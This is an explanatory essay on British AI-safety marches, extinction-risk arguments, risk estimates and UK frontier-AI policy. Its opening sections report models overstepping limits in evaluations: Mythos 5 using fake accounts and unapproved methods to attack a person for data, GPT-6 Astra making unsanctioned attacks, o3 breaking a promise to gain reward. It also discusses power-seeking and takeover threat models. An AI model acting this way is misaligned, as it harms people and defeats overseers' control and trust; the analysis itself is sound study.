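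Other results are more reassuring. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in its own replica of the scenario and found that they took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage when four earlier frontier models worked as coding assistants on safety research. But newer models are not reliably safer. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a September finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

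None of these tests found a system with a lasting goal of its own. Mythos 5 used unapproved methods to try to complete the task it had been set. A sceptic could reasonably call this a security failure, since the institute had connected the test to the internet and has since tightened its controls. But the tests still support the premise as stated, because developers could not be sure what their models would do, and this is getting harder to find out as models get better at recognising tests.

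### Why a system might take control

An AI system with almost any goal, whether curing a disease, winning a lawsuit or collecting stamps, will do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off halfway. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom called it "instrumental convergence", because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones.

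The July incident is a small, real example. Mythos 5 used the fake accounts only to get the data, and nobody had trained it to seek influence over a stranger.

But an AI system would have little reason to take over a country, let alone the world, unless it had long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to finish a coding task this afternoon gains little from a plan that takes years and might fail. Today's models mostly work on tasks that last hours or days, and they may never develop longer-term goals. Carlsmith replies that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that plan over long periods. An AI that could run a business for a year would be worth far more than one that could only write a single report, and training it for that job might also teach it to protect its position.

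How an AI could kill everyone is even more disputed. A superhuman system could run many thousands of copies of itself, break into computers, earn money and pay people to act for it. But it would still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories and to make repairs, so killing everyone early on would also destroy the system. Governments would have soldiers and, presumably, other AI systems to use against it. Those who believe in the danger answer that a patient system would cooperate until it had robots to do the physical work, and that people would probably give it those robots willingly.

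Even a successful takeover might not cause extinction. Campaigners usually argue that it could because the system might regard people as a threat to its plans, or might use up the land, energy and materials that people need to live. However, leaving people alive might take few of the system's resources, and the system might have picked up some concern for them from its training. Current models provide little evidence about either possibility, and this is the most speculative part of the argument.

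### Would companies build it anyway?

In his essay of 12 September calling for slower development, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Less than eight weeks later, METR reported that progress at his company, Anthropic, had doubled in speed. Most of the measured acceleration came before the essay, which makes the contrast less damning, but it still shows that a company can improve its models very quickly while its leader is worried about the result. Staff who share the worry have blamed competition.

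Companies also have good commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Customers don't want an assistant that attacks strangers, and courts can award damages. General Motors gave up its Cruise robotaxi business about a year after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, while its more careful rival Waymo kept growing. If AI companies face similar penalties, the safer ones might outcompete the rest.

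These pressures work best on products that people can see and refuse to buy. The behaviour in the July incident came to light during testing, and the acceleration METR reported comes from AI that Anthropic's own staff use at work. A company can use a model to help design the next one without customers having to trust it first. Nobody could impose penalties after an accident that killed everyone, and a company weighing its own losses has no reason to count most of the harm to everyone else.

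### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in charge throughout.

Their main point about speed is that an invention changes little until companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them and organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they redesigned their buildings to take full advantage of them. The process is even slower in hospitals, courts and power grids, where mistakes can do serious harm. A model can therefore improve greatly on a benchmark without a comparable change in the world.

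Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. However capable it is, it can act only through the accounts, machines and permissions that people give it. Engineers already know many ways to limit its power, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. On this view, a takeover requires people to give enormous authority to a system that has not first been shown to work reliably on less important jobs.

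They also doubt the familiar story in which someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns the planet into paperclips. They argue that a system clever enough to defeat humanity would surely understand what the instruction meant.

The 2026 experiments weaken that last objection because they show that a system can understand what people want without acting on it. The late version of o3 acknowledged the conflict between its promise and its reward, then often broke the promise. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt a real person and then carry it out.

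The argument about slow adoption is stronger, but it doesn't apply well to AI companies, which can use their own new models as soon as they work. If the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research, it could grow inside a few companies while hospitals and other organisations are still deciding whether to buy older models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has its own bottlenecks, such as slow experiments and problems that only appear in the real world. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Narayanan and Kapoor are considering a period of decades.

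The evidence on control partly supports both sides. The AI Security Institute found the July attack, worked out much of what had gone wrong and improved its defences, and no one was hurt. People have made other technologies safer in the same way. But the institute is one of the world's most expert testing bodies, and it had given a powerful model more access than it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on people not making that mistake.

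The disagreement leads to opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can withstand failures and misuse from any source. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. PauseAI's treaty would heavily restrict advanced AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the danger, the treaty would have large drawbacks and little benefit, but if they have underestimated it, better defences might not stop a system more capable than the people running them.

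### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the focus on extinction. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They also said that talk of "powerful digital minds" made the technology sound more impressive than it was and drew attention away from the people who choose to build and sell it.

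This criticism is partly about who gets heard. Ministers have limited time, and a meeting about superintelligence in 2030 may replace one about facial recognition or welfare decisions today. AI companies could also benefit if they are asked about a future catastrophe instead of their present conduct.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the immediate harms of AI. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risk and others headlines about AI's benefits or its immediate harms. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.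 Participants in every group remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

The result is good evidence about readers but much weaker evidence about governments, newspapers or charities, which have limited staff and budgets. A lawmaker who cares about two problems may have time to pursue a bill on only one of them.

Campaigners often reply that both groups want independent testing, disclosure and legal responsibility for harm. This shared interest in regulation helps explain how two very different groups could march together in February. Their aims overlap less on a pause, because halting larger models would leave existing ones in use, along with most of the harm they already do. Whether extinction deserves priority depends on how likely it is, as well as on whether the subject is distracting. Ignoring a substantial chance would be a serious mistake, but campaigning against a negligible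 one takes effort that could help people now.

### What a probability of extinction means

People in the field often ask one another for their "p(doom)", a half-joking term for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. It is a personal probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. A person with a p(doom) of 10% should be as confident of disaster as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Nobody has measured this 10% the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire.

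Carlsmith explained how he reached his own figure by breaking the argument into six steps and estimating the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the previous steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
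| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The method makes disagreements easier to find, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% more than doubles the result, to 11.6%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

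Surveys collect estimates of this risk from many people, usually without asking for the steps behind them. In late 2023, AI Impacts contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. The mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high answers.

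The survey also gives reason to be cautious about such figures. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, as it had in the group's survey a year earlier. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that describing a specific danger made it easier to imagine.

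In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters spend four months on questions about catastrophic risk, sharing arguments and revising their forecasts in stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

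| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No date | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone killed | Within a decade | More than 10% |

Evan Hubinger's figure is more than 26 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period. Individual views vary even more. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

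A track record normally helps people decide which forecasters to believe. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they give a 30% chance of rain, but judging this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts of human extinction can't be judged this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be alive to check them if it did. Survivors will always see a history without extinction, whether the risk was tiny or they were lucky.

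Comparing advanced AI with other events gives different probabilities of extinction depending on which events someone chooses, and no neutral rule determines which comparison is right. Past predictions that a new technology would end the world have all been wrong, which suggests a very low probability, but many species have died out after a more capable one arrived, which suggests a high one.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to trust them less on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but accuracy about mathematics contests does not imply accuracy about whether AI will kill people.

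How the question is asked can affect the answers even more than who is asked. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of extinction from AI of about 5%. The median was below one in a million among people who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Professional researchers may have firmer views, but few have practice in telling a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

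Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They are right that a government shouldn't treat 5% or 10% as a measurement or use it to calculate the precise value of a treaty. But the risk remains even if nobody puts a number on it, and a decision to keep building AI also relies on a guess about that risk. The surveys do establish that many people who build AI can't confidently rule out a disaster, and most industries would have to give a regulator much stronger evidence of safety before going ahead.

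## British government policy and the second London march

When the marchers reached Downing Street on 21 November, Britain had no law written for frontier AI. A company could train a model of any size without asking the government's permission or telling it what the model could do.

### The law Labour promised in 2024

The governing Labour Party had promised to change this. Its 2024 manifesto, quoted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, but by October 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not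 used it.

General laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to AI companies. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, none dedicated to it. None of these regulators requires companies to have a licence to train a frontier model.

Critics in Parliament had complained about the delay for months. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker said that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker cited job seekers whom software had rejected without their knowledge and benefit claimants with little means of redress, rather than the risks of superintelligence.

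The government was cautious mainly because it wanted the economic growth that AI might bring and because most of the companies it would be regulating are American or Chinese. By October ministers were also divided. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Testing by invitation

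Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, rather than a law, to examine new models before and after their release. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. Four months later, Anthropic was reported to have withheld its latest model from the institute. Both can be true, because companies take part voluntarily and can stop when they choose.

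Three days before the march, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an accident. It also doesn't settle what happens if the institute considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees.

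The MPs listed ten gaps in British law. Several matter directly to the marchers, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment and weak controls on what companies do with models before release. The pre-release gap covers both training and a company's internal use of its models, where campaigners expect the greatest danger. A power to halt deployment would fall far short of a pause, since a company could keep training a model it wasn't allowed to sell. But ministers could use it in an emergency, and they had no such power in November. Peers had asked for similar emergency powers in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

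### The Joint Committee's report and the missing reply

The most ambitious proposal for a British law came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), appeared on 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned, but dealt with a different subject, the harm that people were already suffering. The committee had spent more than a year collecting evidence. It heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately harm Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

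The committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objected that large technology companies can pass legal responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counted 20 recommendations, including duties on developers to check for risks and a ban on software that claims to infer people's emotions. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted the regulator to have "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

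The government had two months to reply to the committee and missed the deadline. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners complained that ministers had not replied by the due date of 14 November. The group posted the letter on 1 December, but it is dated 17 November, so it shows only that the government had not replied by 17 November.

The government's other statements suggest what a reply would contain. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit them to any. By early December the position was a little clearer. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international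 agreement on safeguards before introducing an AI law at home.

There is a reasonable case for putting international agreements first. A British law could need rewriting once other countries agreed on different rules, and it would have limited force over companies in California. But ministers could draft a bill while they negotiate. Without a British law, they would be asking other governments to accept independent checks that Britain doesn't legally require itself. The government could start its international work by ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain signed in 2024. The campaigners' letter also asked the prime minister to do this.

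### Pause AI UK's amendment and liability campaign

Pause AI UK had tried to get some of its ideas into law without waiting for an AI bill. Its main opportunity was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled one of the group's proposed amendments for consideration, but amendments from outside the government rarely succeed without ministers' support. The bill, and therefore the amendment, had not become law by 30 November, when the prime minister promised to pass the bill.

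The government tabled a separate amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that ministers tabled it on 19 October to help them find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause much more broadly and argued that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world the companies are based.

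Both descriptions may be accurate, because a government can draft a broad power and intend to use it narrowly. If Smith is right, a cyber security bill would give Britain legal access to frontier models, which would somewhat weaken the argument that American companies are out of Britain's reach. Neither account mentions a power to stop a training run.

The group has also campaigned for an AI liability bill. Liability law determines who pays when a product hurts someone. It couldn't punish a company after human extinction, but a company that spent more on preventing small accidents might also prevent a larger one. The business committee still had inadequate liability on its list of ten gaps in mid-November, and the prime minister's announcement at the end of the month didn't include a liability bill.

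### Andy Burnham's statement of 30 November

Nine days after the march, Andy Burnham made his strongest statement yet about the danger of AI. He was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

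Burnham warned that the world might be close to a "tipping point" for recursive self-improvement, at which AI could improve itself without human direction and in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Alastair, one of the marchers, had told Anadolu essentially the same thing, though Burnham gave no odds of extinction and told MPs he didn't want to create a sense of doom.

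Burnham's main evidence was a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the prime minister quoting from it. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported another of its findings, that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

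A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week had also given Burnham a more immediate reason to act. He thought its speed suggested that the attackers had used AI. He told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

He proposed four international "guardrails":

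- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute was to publish details of new standards for discussion before the Miami meeting of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies. Britain would take over the G20 presidency at that meeting and use it to turn the standards into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI to pursue the technology's benefits and manage its risks. According to the statement, the Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving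 cyber defences and protecting public services.

The first guardrail, making AI do what people want, is the alignment problem, and the institute had just told Burnham that nobody can show current methods will work on stronger systems. If governments applied the guardrail strictly, they would have to stop companies from building such systems until somebody could show that the methods work, which is close to Pause AI UK's position. Burnham didn't draw that conclusion. He asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help.

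The third guardrail would require less of the companies than it seems to. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to something similar in September. A compact would still be useful if it made that access permanent and extended it to companies that hadn't volunteered.

### How the statement compares with the marchers' demands

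Burnham's statement went further towards some of the marchers' demands than others.

| Demand | The government's position by early December |
|---|---|
| Stricter regulation | Partly accepted, through tougher cyber security rules and voluntary testing |
| A law for the most advanced systems | Postponed until after international talks |
| A temporary stop to training larger models | Not offered |
| An international treaty | A compact planned for 2027, without a halt to training |
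| A ban on superintelligence | Rejected in September |

The government accepted the general direction the marchers wanted on regulation, but most of what it asked of AI companies remained voluntary. It also retreated from the manifesto's promise to legislate, and now promises to negotiate before it regulates.

The proposed compact comes closest in form to what Pause AI UK wants, because the group has always argued that a pause needs an international agreement. But G20 agreements are usually political declarations that no court can enforce. The guardrails also describe how companies should build powerful AI, whereas a pause treaty would temporarily forbid them to build it. Marchers who wanted better oversight could fairly feel encouraged by the statement. The prime minister also agreed with much of what those seeking a pause say about the problem, but proposed a different solution.

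The government came closest to an official answer on stopping AI development two months before the march. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by Sobel, and that the government called this the wrong approach. The ban would affect fewer systems than a pause, so a government that rejected it was unlikely to agree to a pause.

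The statement of 30 November does not mention the march, and its timing doesn't show that the march influenced it. Burnham had been planning a global agreement since at least September. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, two months before the march. When Byrne asked about the conversations behind the new principles, Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, the AI companies and other world leaders. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend.

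The institute's letter, the attack on a government department and the companies' own warnings are enough to explain the statement without the march. The crowd outside may still have made the subject feel more urgent, and politicians don't always name everyone who influenced them.

### The march of 5 December

The following Saturday, hundreds of people walked from the BBC to Downing Street again, this time in a march led by Pull the Plug. The group had already used the name "March Against the Machines" for its joint protest with Pause AI UK in February. Extinction Rebellion helped organise the December march.

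Mills wrote the fullest English account, a short article on the website Auton AI News. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", which would also have suited the November march, but the demands were different. The marchers wanted immediate state controls on the expansion of AI and data centres, and campaigners talked about the energy that data centres use. The activist Daze Aghaji joined the march, as did Duncan McCann, head of tech at the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts. The Metropolitan Police reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

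Pull the Plug had planned for a large crowd. Its *Let People Control AI* page advertised a "major national demonstration" and invited supporters to book buses and pay what they could. The sign-up form let people choose to march with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Several hundred people is a modest turnout for a national event with so many possible sources of support. Mills reported "hundreds" at this march and around 1,000 at Pause AI's in November, which suggests that the November crowd was larger. Mills named no source for either number.

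The march attracted some attention abroad. Gulte, a news site in the Indian language Telugu, reported that the protesters feared job losses and growing inequality. It also described the giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg, an obvious image for a protest about corporate power. Judging by the reports, the November march had nothing as easy to photograph.

Afterwards, Pull the Plug planned a people's assembly to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. Transformer pointed out that earlier movements on climate and the economy had often asked for such assemblies and rarely made much headway.

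### Where Pull the Plug and Pause AI UK disagree

Pull the Plug is mainly concerned with AI that already exists, which a pause would leave in use. Its complaint about copyright is the clearest example, because companies have already trained models on writers' and artists' work, and a pause would not compensate those writers and artists. A pause would also not stop surveillance by shops and police forces, which can recognise faces with software they already own.

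A pause would help more with jobs, but only partly. Employers could keep replacing people with today's models, but they wouldn't get new models that can do work today's can't. In its Pull The Plug call to march, the group also complained that the government and technology companies had promised new jobs and that "we've seen none of that". Pause AI UK doesn't need to take a position on this, because its argument would be just as strong if AI were creating many jobs.

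Pull the Plug sees data centres as a source of environmental damage and wants their expansion brought under control. Pause AI UK is interested in them mainly because governments could find the chips there and check what companies are training. Running a data centre entirely on clean power would address much of the environmental objection, but it wouldn't address Pause AI UK's concern about what companies train there. A pause could leave existing data centres using as much electricity as before, since companies would still need them to run their current models.

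The deepest disagreement between the two groups may be about democratic control. Pull the Plug wants ordinary people to hear the evidence and decide through a citizens' assembly with binding powers, whereas Pause AI UK wants a pause, at least for now. An assembly might recommend a pause, but it might also prefer faster development with better protection for workers, and Pull the Plug would have to accept that decision if it is serious about binding powers.

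Pull the Plug and Pause AI UK agree that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. According to Mills, Pull the Plug argues that policy shouldn't rest on frameworks designed by the companies it is supposed to govern. Pause AI UK made a similar point when Google released a model without its promised safety report. Neither group opposes AI altogether. Much of the public probably shares these views. Real Media cited a representative British survey in which about nine in ten people wanted fairness, safety and benefit to society to come before economic gains, speed or international competition.

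The two causes can fit together. Sobel, for example, chaired the inquiry into AI's present effects on human rights and also proposed the ban on superintelligence. One AI act could create a regulator to deal with discrimination and surveillance and also include a power to stop dangerous training runs.

The government's original plan was much narrower. A witness quoted in evidence on the UK Parliament website said ministers had described the promised bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness feared it would do nothing meaningful about systems already in use. Pause AI UK could support a bill like that if it were strict enough, but Pull the Plug would have little reason to. Because no bill is before Parliament, neither group has had to decide whether to back a law that left out the other's concerns.

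## Whether marches of this kind change policy

Joseph Miller plans for Pause AI UK to keep growing and to have an organisation ready when a serious AI accident frightens the country. He told Transformer's reporter at King's Cross in February that the march there "will be tiny compared to what comes next". Pause AI UK never expected several hundred people to persuade a prime minister to back a pause.

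### Two routes to a pause

Miller described two ways this could work in his June 2026 review of the group's year. In the first, Pause AI UK becomes a lobby with 10,000 committed volunteers. Twenty of them in each constituency email their MP and go to meetings together, until every MP backs an AI bill. His model is the American sugar lobby. He quoted a politician who had crossed the industry and then got five weeks of phone calls from people who made pumps or boxes for sugar producers.

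Twenty volunteers for each of the 650 MPs would be 13,000 people rather than 10,000. The chapter had about 20 people working behind the scenes in June. Growing from 20 to even 10,000 would take nine doublings, or just over five years at one doubling every seven months. Starting from the roughly 100 people who reliably attend events, it would take a little under four years. The sugar workers were also defending their own wages, which is a stronger reason to ring a politician than most volunteers have.

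The second route is a march of a million people that would force the prime minister to open negotiations. A warning shot would first make the danger obvious to millions. Pause AI UK would then immediately announce a protest, and volunteers would share the sign-up page.

On both routes, Miller expects most new supporters to join because of AI progress itself, so the group spends little effort on persuading the public. He pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry as a bell curve, with more of them becoming worried as the systems improve.

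On a bell curve, each equal step in the evidence multiplies the worried share of the population by less than the step before. If the evidence moves from three standard deviations below the average person's threshold to two, the worried share rises about seventeenfold, from 0.13% to 2.3%. The next step multiplies it by seven, and the one after that by three. Steady doubling would therefore need the evidence to arrive faster and faster, which Miller expects because he thinks AI is improving exponentially. But the surge in September followed one researcher's resignation, and people seem to respond to what insiders say about AI at least as much as to the systems themselves.

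### A 0.5% chance or a 7.5% chance

The reader who had questioned the seven-month doubling, apparently Michaël Trazzi, also estimated the probability of the second route at 0.5%. At the current rate of growth, about 10,000 people would be marching by early 2029, so a warning shot would have to make the crowd 100 times larger. The reader multiplied a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance of a big enough warning shot and a 10% chance that the government would act because of the protest.

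Miller objected that the last two numbers depend on each other. He thought a government that ignores a million marchers in normal times might well listen to them just after an AI disaster, so a response would be fairly likely after a warning shot. He was very unsure how likely a warning shot was, but suggested 30%. He gave no figure for the government's response, so the 50% in the second row is only an illustration.

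| Estimate | Growth continues | Big enough warning shot | Government responds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Miller's objections, with an illustrative last figure | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5% |

Miller was right about the method. Probabilities can be multiplied like this only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. If "fairly likely" meant 30%, the answer would be 4.5%, and if it meant 70%, it would be 10.5%.

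But the 7.5% is the chance that the whole scenario happens, not the chance that Pause AI UK causes a pause. The reader pointed out that a huge march might happen without the group, and that Britain might have too little influence to bring about a treaty. If the group made the difference one time in five, and British negotiations led to a working treaty one time in ten, the 7.5% would shrink to 0.15%, or about one in 670. The one-in-five and one-in-ten figures are also illustrations, and nobody has good evidence for either.

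A warning shot would also make it harder to tell how much the group had contributed, because the worse the accident, the more likely ministers would be to act even if nobody marched. Miller's evidence that organisers matter is that London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. He admitted there were "a million confounders", and London's hundreds of AI safety researchers are an obvious one.

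Neither counted smaller successes, such as a liability law, or a pause reached by the first route. The cost is around £100,000 a year, so donors might reasonably accept a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe if they can't find a better use for the money.

### What rain did to the Tea Party

Big protests usually happen when opinion is already changing, so it is hard to tell whether they cause anything. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a new conservative movement in the United States, held more than 500 rallies against taxes and government spending. Fewer people attend a rally in the rain. Among places equally likely to have rain in April, chance determined which ones had it that day, so any later political difference between the wet and dry places probably came from the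 size of the rallies.

The Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections was 1.9 percentage points higher where an extra 0.1% of the population protested. Sitting members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other days between 1980 and 2008, and no other date produced as large a combined effect. The method assumes that rain changed politics only by changing attendance. Rain might also have made the rallies less inspiring, though that would still mean the rallies mattered.

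The average attendance at the Tea Party rallies was 815, which is within the range of estimates for Pause AI UK's November march. That is encouraging for small marches, but the Tea Party held hundreds of rallies on the same day, with at least 440,000 people in total. In Britain, 0.1% of the population is nearly 70,000 people, though in a single constituency it is only about 100.

The likely explanation for the effect is also a reason to protest locally. Madestam and colleagues thought people met at the rallies, formed local groups and went on to persuade their neighbours. They doubted that the rallies worked only by showing politicians what voters wanted, because politicians can't learn about local opinion from a crowd kept small by rain, and because the effect on politicians didn't fade as they learned more from other sources. If so, Pause AI UK might gain more from 100 people in a marginal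 constituency than from the same 100 on Whitehall. What the November marchers did afterwards would also matter more than their number.

However, the Tea Party gives little support to the group's slow build-up. It grew from a few small protests in February 2009 to hundreds of rallies in April, so a movement doesn't necessarily need years of small protests before a big one.

### Protests that changed votes and protests that didn't

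The American civil rights movement influenced people who never went near a protest, because they saw it in the news. Organisers often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcast. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Using differences in rainfall, Wasow estimated that they moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the election.

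Public attention can also fade quickly. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Pause AI UK may likewise lose the attention of the people who signed up in September. The British news in November also did little to help the group.

More recent protests have mostly achieved less. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including the environment, guns and immigration. The protests produced a lot of online activity but hardly changed people's policy views, voting intentions or the laws politicians proposed. The Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd were the exception. They increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislative activity on race.

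These results are compatible with the Tea Party study if protest usually fails and occasionally works very well. Ozden and Glover reached that conclusion in *Protest movements*, a review for Social Change Lab. They found solid evidence that protests can shift the opinions of about 2–5% of the population, but weaker evidence that protests change policy. A small chance of a large effect may be enough for a donor, but a minister deciding how to respond to one march would be right to assume that it is probably not one of the rare successes.

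### Just Stop Oil and the problem of being understood

The best recent British evidence concerns Just Stop Oil, a climate group that blocked roads and interrupted sporting events between 2022 and 2025 to make the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) uses newspaper coverage and opinion polls to assess whether the group damaged its cause.

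In April 2023, Just Stop Oil's small, disruptive protests got more coverage than a peaceful Extinction Rebellion march in London that was at least 100 times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. The number of articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a similar rise in articles about Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the protests caused the increase.

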